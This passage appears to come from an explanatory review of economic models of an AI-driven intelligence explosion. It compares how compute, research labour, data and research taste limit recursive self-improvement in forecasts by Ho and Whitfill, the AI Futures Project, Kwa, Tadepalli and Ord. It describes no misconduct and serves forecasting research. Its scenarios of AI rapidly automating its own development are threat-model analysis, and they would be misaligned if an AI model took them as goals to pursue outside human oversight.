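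Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a large effect in recent years. He counts the switch to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as one, but notes that it too depends on having the right data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Ho and Whitfill's formula omits this spending. If data spending grew faster than staff and compute, true research effort also grew faster than they assume, and r is lower.

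Some of the gains credited to data come from compute. Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the result looks like a thirtyfold improvement in software, even though somebody had to train the large model first. A company with fixed hardware could still use distillation, but only from models its hardware could already train.

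*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment in which most of the improvement came from better data rather than from better ways of building and training models. The models were small, however, and the write-up notes that data quality may matter less for large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from a mixture of good and bad text. It also describes much research on model design as removing obstacles to further scaling. Such work would show little benefit in a small model.

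It isn't clear which way this moves the forecast. If better data requires human experts, AI labour can't replace them until it matches their knowledge. But Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI could filter data, check answers and write new practice problems itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* addresses a different worry, that progress has depended on ever more data. It argues that software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so an explosion doesn't require a growing amount of data. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that AI could have found the past improvements without the human-made data that companies bought.

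### Giving compute all the credit

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take labour out of the equation altogether:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

In this model, E is experiment compute, and no number of AI researchers can make up for a lack of it. The forecasters acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion. They chose it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they say their forecast would no longer be valid if such an explosion began.

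They wanted to forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, training compute raises the time horizon directly, and experiment compute raises it through better algorithms. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

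OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the forecast, AI then reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the past trend would suggest. A model that credited past software progress to researchers would predict a shorter delay, or none, if AI had taken over the research by then.

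Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the language models share the same algorithms and differ mainly in size. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it can't show whether researchers or experiments produced the algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical models would pass the same test.

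In an appendix, the paper adds human researchers, using Ho and Whitfill's numbers, and finds that halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. The calculation appears to swap the shares of labour and compute, because α is labour's exponent but is set to 0.67, which is Ho and Whitfill's share for compute. Correcting this would make compute matter slightly more, so the conclusion still holds. But the calculation assumes that staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's recently had, so it can't show that labour would matter so little if AI increased it a thousandfold.

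Compute might also deserve credit for a reason that has nothing to do with experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important algorithms gave larger gains in larger training runs, so some of the software progress that modelers credit to research happened because companies scaled up. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version:

capability = min(A, T) × T

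where T is training compute. If T is 1,000, raising A from 100 to 1,000 makes the model ten times as capable, and raising it any further does nothing until T grows. A researcher who looked only at a period when T was always ahead of A would see steady gains from better algorithms, with no sign of the coming limit. Even allowing for this dependence on scale, Ho gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is inside Davidson's range.

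### Experiments that could separate the two

It is hard to tell from history how much researchers and compute each contributed to software progress, because companies increased both together. An experiment could vary them separately. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and counting the useful improvements each group finds. They also suggest training models on old and new data to measure how much progress came from data, and testing how well methods from small runs carry over to large ones.

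*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes randomising labour as well as compute, which would measure the compute share without assumptions about markets. If 10% more compute helped twice as much as 10% more labour, compute's share would be two thirds, whatever the company paid for either. Comparing teams with very different mixtures of the two could also show whether compute and labour are complements. Because such a trial would be expensive with human staff, the paper suggests using AI labour. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

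None of these would be conclusive. A trial of a few months could measure the immediate effect of more compute but not how quickly ideas run out, which r also depends on. The results might not hold for a workforce a thousand times larger, and only a few companies can afford tests at frontier scale. One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal thought it would be more useful to study what still prevents AI from doing research tasks, such as how much data it needs to learn a new skill.

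Ho and Whitfill also describe a test that needs no new experiments, which is to look at researchers who move between companies with very different amounts of compute. Labour deserves more of the credit if the same people keep making the important discoveries wherever they work, and compute deserves more if the discoveries keep coming from whichever companies have the most chips. Companies with many chips also attract the best researchers, so the most informative moves are those of strong researchers to companies with little compute.

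## Separating coding from research judgment in the AI Futures models

Most takeoff models treat research labour as a single input, so scarce compute limits a programmer and a research director in the same way. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, models coding and research taste separately. Coding covers writing, running and monitoring experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. Once every experiment is coded and waiting for chips, adding programmers hardly helps, but better taste still makes each experiment more useful.

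### The April 2025 forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long the leading company in AI 2027 would need to get from automated coding to superintelligence if its compute for training and experiments stopped growing. For each step, they guessed how long people would take without AI and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
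|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of no time at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | |

A superhuman coder works 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer, and the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for each of its researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected coding to become about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still choose them. They expected most of the gain to come from using chips better, for example by assigning all of them to the most urgent project or catching bugs before a run started.

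Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research by first imagining that everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast, leaving each person a thirtieth of the usual compute per hour of thought. They guessed that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of its present level, so research would go about 7 times as fast instead of 30. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because the copies would share blind spots, which gave a 26-fold speedup. They also adjusted the answers from the interviews Forethought published, which gave 24, and settled on 25.

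The 22% is based on weak evidence. It comes from AI 2027's informal survey of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that a tenth of the compute would mean a 40% slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a larger slowdown of 60% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also conducted the survey of eight researchers that Davidson cited, which covered current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median estimate was about a sixfold speed-up if everyone were as good as the best researcher, but only 3.25-fold if they matched the best in research taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland used only the 3.25 figure for AI beyond the best human researcher, because they thought limited compute would by then leave little to gain from better engineering. They defined a superintelligent AI researcher as two such steps above the best human,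 which multiplies the speed-up by about 10 (3.25 × 3.25), from 25 to 250.

Some critics argue that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the limit applies only if the experiments stay the same. If AI chooses experiments that are each worth three times as much, progress triples even if nobody runs them any faster.

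The forecast's median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year. Its weakest part is the guesses about unaided human progress. For the last step, the 80% range of these guesses is 2.4 to a million years. In episode 50 (2026) of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said it was hard even to know how to ask people about these times.

### Throughput multiplied by taste

In December 2025, the group replaced this method with a single simulation that covers both the years before automated coding and the takeoff after it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces the simulation, and the same announcement appeared on a discussion site as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). There Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher, summarised the equations after talking to the modelers. Leaving out constants and using K for experiment compute, L for coding labour and A for software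 efficiency, they are:

X = [α · (K^ζ)^ρ + (1 − α) · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F = T · X

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F

X is experiment throughput, roughly the number of useful experiments the company completes. Research effort, F, is throughput multiplied by research taste, T. The last line is the shared growth equation with λ set to 1. The model accounts for losses from duplicated work in throughput instead, where four times as many programmers count as only twice the labour. Compute also has diminishing returns, through the exponent ζ.

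| Parameter | Median or default value |
|---|---|
| ρ between coding labour and experiment compute | −0.155 |
| ζ, the exponent on experiment compute | 0.65 |
| ρ between different coding tasks | −2 |
| Taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile (median researcher = 1) | 3.7 |
| β, how fast ideas get harder to find | 0.315 |

Coding labour, L, combines the work of human programmers and AI, which gradually takes over more coding tasks. With ρ at −2, the tasks not yet automated limit coding more than they do in Davidson's 2023 model. If AI supplies unlimited labour on half the tasks and people move to the other half, coding labour rises at most 2.8-fold, compared with 8-fold at Davidson's ρ of −0.5.

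The simulation measures AI's research taste in standard deviations above or below the median human researcher, and raises it by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute. AI replaces the researchers it has overtaken, and the company's taste is the average across AI and the remaining researchers. This average rises slowly at first, while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once the company relies entirely on AI's judgment.

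### How the modelers limited the gain from coding

α and ρ are hard to guess directly, so the modelers instead asked how much progress would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labour but today's compute and taste. The second answer sets the ceiling on throughput. Lifland told AXRP that this ceiling is about 15 times today's speed in the model, but Kwa reports a 90% range of 2 to 201 times.

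A ceiling of 15 and a ρ of −0.155 imply an α of about 0.66. The equation then gives these speeds when experiment compute and taste stay fixed:

| Coding labour | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| Today's | 1 |
| 100 times | 2.0 |
| 10,000 times | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 15 |

Even a millionfold increase in coding labour gets only a third of the way to the ceiling. Thirty copies of every programmer, each working 30 times as fast, would speed up research about fourfold, if faster work involves no duplication. That is close to the fivefold speedup Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated in April by a different method.

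Scarce compute also matters more when coding labour is abundant. The equation implies that a company with today's staff would work at 36% of its present speed if its experiment compute were cut to a tenth, close to the 40% assumed in April. With unlimited coding labour, the same cut would reduce its speed to 22%.

### From free coding to better taste

Suppose a company with fixed compute increases its coding labour a millionfold, so its research goes 5.2 times as fast. Doubling its coding labour again would add only 5% to that speed. Doubling its research taste would double the speed to 10.4, because taste multiplies throughput and isn't subject to the formula's cap. With unlimited coding the speed would be 15, and doubling taste would raise it to 30. Reaching 30 without better taste would take 2.9 times as much compute.

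This first jump doesn't last if taste then stops improving, because ideas get harder to find. At a β of 0.315, progress is 4.3 times slower by the time software is 100 times as efficient. Further acceleration depends on how quickly better software improves taste. This rate, m, is the number of times taste doubles when software efficiency doubles once. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies its growth rate by 2^(m − β), so progress speeds up if m is larger than β, whatever the ceiling on throughput.

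The median values give an m of 0.248. For a company with fixed compute and unlimited coding, software would then improve at these multiples of today's rate:

| Software efficiency | Taste stays fixed (m = 0) | Median case (m = 0.248) | Faster gains in taste (m = 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 times | 3.5 | 11 | 28 |
| 10,000 times | 0.8 | 8 | 52 |

In the median case, progress slows so gradually that it is still eight times as fast as today after a 10,000-fold improvement. A lower ceiling would shrink every number in the table by the same factor, without changing whether each column rises or falls.

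AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity. In it, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. In the median case, taste doubles each time software becomes about 16 times as efficient. For each doubling, the company has to increase its total accumulated research effort 2.4-fold, but it works only twice as fast as during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. With AI 2027's median parameters, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Matching that would require an m of 0.63, two and a half times the new median.

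Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 model has the same condition in different symbols. Their deflated r has a median of 1.2, while the corresponding ratio in the AI Futures model, m/β, is 0.79. Progress therefore accelerates in the median case of their model but not in that of the AI Futures model, though each model's range is wide enough to include the other's result.

### Estimating m and β

The modelers estimated m from the difference in taste between median and top researchers, which they took mainly from surveys, and from how fast AI moves through the human range. Nobody had measured that speed for research taste, so they used AI's record in other domains. If a 3.7-fold difference in taste spans 3.1 standard deviations, an m of 0.248 means that AI gains about 1.35 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

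A modest change in the first part would reverse the median result. If the best researchers got 5.3 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, instead of 3.7 times, m would equal β. A survey of a dozen people is too small to reliably distinguish 3.7 from 5.3.

The modelers estimate β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and fitting it to the progress made since, so the estimate again depends on how they credit past progress. One of the modelers posted figures for OpenAI online that have software improving tenfold a year. In these equations, those figures give a β of about 0.30 if human taste stayed constant. With Ho and Whitfill's threefold software growth, β would be about 0.64. The slower growth might also raise the estimate of m, because AI would have moved through the human range with less growth in effective compute, but m would have to more than double to match the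 proportional increase in β.

### The forecasts

Lifland runs the simulation with his own parameters and then adjusts the results for what it leaves out:

| | Simulation | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Median time from automated coder to superintelligence | 5 years | 2 years |
| Chance that this takes less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
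| Chance that this takes less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff, which is a less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder milestone of April 2025. A taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of simulations, and 17% are at least as explosive as AI 2027's median case. Many of the others still reach superintelligence within a few years because compute keeps growing in this model.

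Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the simulation gives for two main reasons. AI could speed up chip design and production, which the model omits. Companies with abundant AI labour could also move to kinds of research that need less compute. Both reasons are plausible, but the second weakens the case for the throughput formula, which assumes that coding and compute combine in the same way however abundant coding becomes.

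Adding experiment compute to the model pushed back the median forecast for a superhuman coder by about a year, out of a total delay of five years compared with a version of the earlier forecast. The largest part of the delay, about two years, came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Lifland told AXRP that one error in the old model's estimate of this help was the assumption that AI which doubled the speed of research would keep software growing twice as fast indefinitely, even as the easy ideas ran out.

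Kokotajlo makes similar adjustments and expects superintelligence about a year and a half after an automated coder. He wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that his forecast for automated coding had moved only from about 2027 to 2029. In January 2026, the group corrected an error in its comparison with AI 2027, which made the new model's takeoff slightly slower. In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, Lifland kept his two-year median for takeoff but put his 80th percentile at ten years or perhaps more. He thought rapid progress since the last official forecast might make his date for automated coding earlier.

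### Which assumptions move the takeoff

In Kwa's summary, the length of takeoff is most sensitive to how fast AI's taste improves. Several other parameters can push it beyond six and a half years:

- the difference in taste between median and top researchers
- the taste of the first automated coder
- the growth rate of software in 2024
- how much progress slows with a tenth of the experiment compute
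- the ceiling on research speed with unlimited coding, mainly because its range is so wide

The growth rate for 2024 matters because faster past progress from the same research effort implies a lower β. Uncertainty about the ceiling has a more direct effect. All else equal, unlimited coding would double the speed of research at the bottom of the ceiling's range and multiply it by about 200 at the top.

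An exchange in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* shows that compute growth also affects takeoff speed. Kwa noticed that a setting meant to affect only the date of automated coding also lengthened the takeoff that followed, from 2.7 years to more than 4. In reply, one of the modelers used a different setting to delay automated coding to about the same date, around the start of 2040, and got the same takeoff of four years and two months. The later date itself had slowed the takeoff, mostly because compute grows more slowly by then in the model. The modeler added that such settings can also change how efficient AI coding is when takeoff begins.

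### Whether taste can escape the shortage of experiments

The main objection came from a reader who had raised the same point with Davidson. The reader argued that taste is a sense of which experiments are likely to be informative, and that researchers can learn it only from their own or other people's experiments. Textbooks and interviews with experts could give AI a good start. But taste goes out of date as research moves on to larger models and new kinds of data, so AI would need new experiments to maintain it.

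If this is right, a shortage of compute limits taste as well as throughput, so the two are less separate than the equations assume. The simulation makes taste depend on effective compute alone. A simulated company with fixed hardware could therefore keep improving its taste, up to an assumed maximum, without learning anything new from experiments. The reader acknowledged that AI might compensate by learning more from each experiment. But m is already below β in the median case, so even a small loss would make acceleration less likely. None of the modelers answered this objection in the discussion.

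Kwa questioned whether the human scale holds far above the human range. If 3 standard deviations improve the choice of experiments by a factor of 3.7, then 9 improve it by a factor of about 50, and nobody knows whether AI that far above the human median would choose experiments 50 times as well. The modelers replied that the model's limit on taste makes gains taper off beyond the human range. They also cited a survey of 12 people whose answers roughly fit a constant percentage gain per standard deviation within the human range, but told readers to give the survey very little weight.

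Kwa also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. A few of the best people often choose the direction for everyone else, so their taste may matter far more than it would in an average. The modelers had meant to change this but ran out of time. They also acknowledged that the model leaves out ways human and AI judgment might complement each other.

The throughput formula has a similar extrapolation problem. People estimated its parameters by imagining today's researchers with more or less compute, or with unlimited programmers. Superhuman AI researchers might find ways to run each experiment with less compute, or coordinate so well that large teams duplicate less work. Kwa wasn't sure whether such gains would differ from an increase in taste. In these equations they would differ in at least one way, because better coordination among programmers would leave the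 ceiling on throughput in place, whereas better taste multiplies it.

The model also divides compute between experiments, training and AI programmers in fixed proportions. Kwa asked why it doesn't use the best division instead. One of the modelers answered that the best division depends on the goal, and that a company that wanted the best possible AI model on 31 December would spend all its compute on experiments until some point in the year, then switch all of it to training. The modeler also suspected that moving chips between experiments and AI programmers would speed up research in the simulation. If so, the model slightly exaggerates the compute shortage for whichever use gets too little.

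Another gap is the time needed for work that has to happen in sequence. Kokotajlo wrote in the announcement that he wanted to think more about this, because the model assumes that compute for experiments will be the main constraint. Better taste would ease that constraint without removing it, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer rounds of them.

Lifland told AXRP that essentially no public research had studied how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable, although current models might be good enough for useful tests, such as predicting the results of experiments. Such a test could estimate m much more directly than the comparison with other domains does. Using experiments unlike those in the AI's training data would be most informative, because it would also show how quickly taste goes out of date.

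### Kwa's model without separate taste

Kwa thought that the AI Futures Model had too many parameters and relied too heavily on METR's time horizon. Changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, he published a smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use the time horizon.

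Kwa treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding requires, and ignores the superhuman taste that might come later. All research labour therefore goes into one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · [L/(1 − f)]^a · C^ζ

L is now human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. (Kwa writes α for a, the exponent on labour.) People do only the remaining tasks, so at 99% automation each one gets 100 times as much human time. Automated tasks never hold research back, and f approaches 100% without reaching it.

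The automated fraction follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Raising it from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Labour's share of the two exponents, a/(a + ζ), is between 0.12 and 0.35, so compute's share is between 0.65 and 0.88. Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 is near the bottom of compute's range.

In Kwa's median forecast, AI has automated 99% of AI research and development by 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times today's in most simulations, and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient. The forecast depends mostly on β and on how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Labour's share has little effect on the date because labour and compute both grow quickly. Compute rises 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Kwa finds that compute contributes more than labour to the growth in research output.

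Under this equation, if compute is fixed, automation would speed up research much less than it increases labour. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, a is about 0.21, so the hundredfold gain in labour from 99% automation would make research about 2.6 times as fast.

Kwa combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, whereas the AI Futures Model treats them as slight complements. When Kwa asked why, Lifland answered that Cobb-Douglas would allow infinitely fast progress with infinite compute and a fixed workforce, which he considered implausible. Kwa finds this less implausible. He guesses that infinite compute would produce superintelligence within days or weeks, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times, and would allow much greater speed-ups after that. The AI Futures Model's median values imply a limit of about 1,000 times with infinite compute, so its predictions differ from Kwa's less during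 the first few weeks than afterwards.

Kwa adds that the choice makes little difference in his model because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. The arithmetic mostly supports him. With an α of 0.66 and no loss from duplicated work, raising labour 100-fold makes research 4.9 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 3.5 times as fast at a ρ of −0.155. Raising labour 10-fold makes it 2.2 and 2.0 times as fast, respectively.

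Leaving out taste makes a much larger difference. In METR's model, once most research is automated, each doubling of software on fixed hardware raises research effort by a factor of at most 2^0.23, with every parameter at its most favourable value. That exponent is below 0.3, the lowest β that Kwa allows, so progress without more compute or staff always slows down. At the middle of his ranges, the exponent is about 0.07, compared with the AI Futures Model's m of 0.248. Kwa therefore presents his model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and warns that takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

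## Models that count only the compute that runs AI researchers

An AI company could run far more AI researchers than it could supply with compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI took no more compute to run than today's systems, OpenAI could have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. If the chips available for experiments stayed the same, each AI researcher would get less than a thousandth of the experiment compute that a human researcher gets now.

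Some takeoff models include an enormous workforce of AI researchers but leave out the compute needed for their experiments. These models can show whether AI labour would grow fast enough for an intelligence explosion, but not whether the researchers would have enough compute to test their ideas.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Karthik Tadepalli built a model of this kind in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026. The model divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't yet do at all. The standard growth equation instead assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

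The company has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of inference compute. Capability, f, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, ν, is the amount of work that a unit of compute does on those tasks. Both rise with A, which here means the general level of AI technology:

1 − f = A^(−μ)

ν = c · A^η

The exponents μ and η determine how quickly better technology raises capability and efficiency, and c is a constant. AI's share of the tasks approaches 100% without reaching it. A CES function combines the tasks as complements, and the company divides its people and chips optimally among them.

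Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of another 9,000. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the model gives these amounts of research effort, measured in researchers:

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 9,000 researchers | AI labour worth 18,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 4,700 | 5,900 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 18,400 | 366,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 19,000 | 134 million |

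When AI can do half the tasks, cheaper AI labour barely helps, because people still have to do the other half, and that limits progress. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the company already gets full use out of all its labour. Automating more tasks then spreads the same AI labour over more work and adds nothing until that labour becomes cheaper.

A lasting acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find:

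r_E = λη ÷ β > 1

r_C = λμ ÷ [(1 − σ) · β] > 1

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of AI labour doubles r_E times (the efficiency return) and the ceiling set by human tasks doubles r_C times (the capability return). In the long run, the lower return determines whether progress speeds up. Progress can speed up without full automation, because the ceiling can rise fast enough while people still do a shrinking share of the work.

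### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, g_ν, by the growth rate of research effort, g_F. Both are logarithmic rates per year.

Half of the weight in g_ν goes to an estimate based on the prices of open-weight models. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, these prices imply that the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 3.22-fold a year, a continuous growth rate in efficiency of 1.17. The other half is split equally among three estimates of growth in training efficiency: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for the part of the gains reported by Gundlach and colleagues that doesn't depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year. Research effort grows at 0.86, the rate at which AI companies have added staff, so the efficiency return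 is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

This return is very close to the threshold, and it depends on which estimates are used. Dropping the 0.09 estimate and dividing its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the return to 1.24. Using only the inference estimate, which is closest to the quantity used in the model, would raise it to 1.36.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon by assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer:

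r_C = k · s · g_h ÷ [(1 − σ) · g_F]

The time horizon grows at g_h = 1.93 a year, so it doubles every 131 days. Software accounts for a share s = 0.46 of that growth, and training compute for the rest. The number k describes how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The value σ = 0.61 comes from GATE. With these values, the capability return is 3.45.

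That looks well above 1, but k depends on very little data. Tadepalli estimated k from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Using the 27 tasks that took more than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to 1.37. If the time horizon also grew at its slower average rate for 2019–2025, the return would be 0.92, too low for an explosion.

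### How often both conditions hold

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if researchers knew each input exactly:

| Input | Baseline | Range | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency (g_ν) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research effort (g_F) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
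| Spread of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon (g_h) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Less than 1% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency improves too slowly in 37%, only capability does in 7%, and both do in the remaining 7%. The return on efficiency is lower than the return on capability in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

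The model produces an explosion in 49% of draws, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of one. The draws are from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which comes from different periods and often measures something slightly different from the model's parameters.

The 45% also depends on which inputs the model has. Efficiency progress is the most important unknown among these six, but the contribution of experiment compute might matter more if it were included as a seventh. Similarly, the finding that efficiency is usually the bottleneck is based on comparing efficiency only with capability, and a shortage of experiments could limit progress more than either.

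### Why the low sensitivity to σ does not apply to experiments

Learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty in these simulations. But all the compute in the model runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli warns that the model "does not describe the conditions under which training compute bottlenecks or experimental compute bottlenecks" might stop an explosion. The 2% figure therefore doesn't show that substitution between compute and researchers hardly matters in the dispute over compute bottlenecks.

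Tadepalli's σ measures how well work on one research task can replace work on another, and therefore how much the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. It appears in the formula for the capability return but not the efficiency return. The efficiency return is usually the lower of the two, so changing σ rarely changes the outcome.

At the baseline values, an explosion still occurs even if σ is 0. The capability return falls from 3.45 to 1.35, but it stays above 1 because AI keeps taking over tasks and the human share of the work keeps shrinking. A fixed supply of experiments does not become less of a constraint in this way. If σ between experiments and researchers were 0 and today's inputs were balanced, adding AI researchers would not speed up research at all.

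The range for σ adds to the confusion because its lower end of 0 comes from Whitfill and Wu, who estimated substitution between researchers and near-frontier experiments. Tadepalli acknowledges that their estimates are only indirect evidence about substitution between AI labour and human researchers. The simulations therefore use Whitfill and Wu's estimate without modelling a shortage of compute for near-frontier experiments.

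### Adding experiments to the calculation

If experiments contributed to past software progress, research effort grew faster than staff did. With the compute share of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's spending, research effort grew at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the top of the range for g_F and doesn't report a separate result for it. Dividing the central estimate of efficiency growth, 0.92, by 1.15 lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80, which no longer supports an explosion. Only about 29% of Tadepalli's draws for efficiency growth exceed 1.15, whereas the efficiency condition holds in 56% of the published simulations.

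The simulations give this possibility little weight. Tadepalli had no separate source for the bottom of the range for g_F, 0.64, and chose it to make the range symmetric around 0.86. A draw is therefore as likely to imply that research effort grew more slowly than staff as it is to allow for growing experiment compute.

The 0.80 would apply only if the supply of useful experiments grew as fast as AI labour. If the supply stays fixed, both returns must also be multiplied by labour's share, 1 − α, under Cobb-Douglas. With compute growing at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.86, the two corrections together give:

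| Compute share (α) | Efficiency return | Capability return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Tadepalli's baseline) | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.85 |

The efficiency return falls below 1 when the compute share exceeds about 4%, and the capability return falls below 1 when it exceeds about 62%. At a share of 67%, an explosion would require AI labour to become more than 30 times cheaper every year. Fewer than one in a thousand of Tadepalli's draws are that high.

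Neither correction applies under Cobb-Douglas if only near-frontier experiments are useful and their number has stayed constant.

If experiments and labour were strong complements, an efficiency return of 1.07 would be enough only if each doubling of efficiency led to at least 0.93 doublings in the supply of useful experiments. The rough estimate based on the size of published experiments was about 0.2 doublings, which was probably too low.

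*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids part of the problem by treating experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs, either of which can become scarce.

Tadepalli's main result is that automating more of AI research would not be enough for an explosion unless AI labour also kept getting cheaper. If experiments turn out not to be scarce, reports that AI does a growing share of a company's research would be incomplete evidence of an explosion without figures for what that work costs.

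### AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency

Ord makes the same omission in a simpler model, which he uses to study the mathematics of explosive growth rather than to forecast it. He assumes that AI does all the research and defines its labour as

L = C · A

where C is the compute devoted to AI improving itself and A is its efficiency. Putting this into the growth equation gives

dA/dt = θ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

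Growth is explosive if the exponent on efficiency (A) is above 1. Ord holds compute (C) constant because he expects efficiency to grow much faster. Doubling C would make progress 2^λ times as fast at any given efficiency, so any explosion would happen sooner, but it wouldn't change the exponent, which determines whether one happens.

That conclusion depends on using all of C to run AI researchers. If research also needs a fixed supply of experiment compute, and this combines with the AI researchers' labor in a Cobb-Douglas function, the exponent becomes 1 + λ(1 − α) − β, where α is the compute share. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for λ and β, the exponent is 1.35 without experiments, 1.05 at a compute share of 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.67. Ord's separate limit, the time needed to complete each feedback loop, could represent an experiment that takes a month to run, but not a shortage of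 chips for running more experiments at once.

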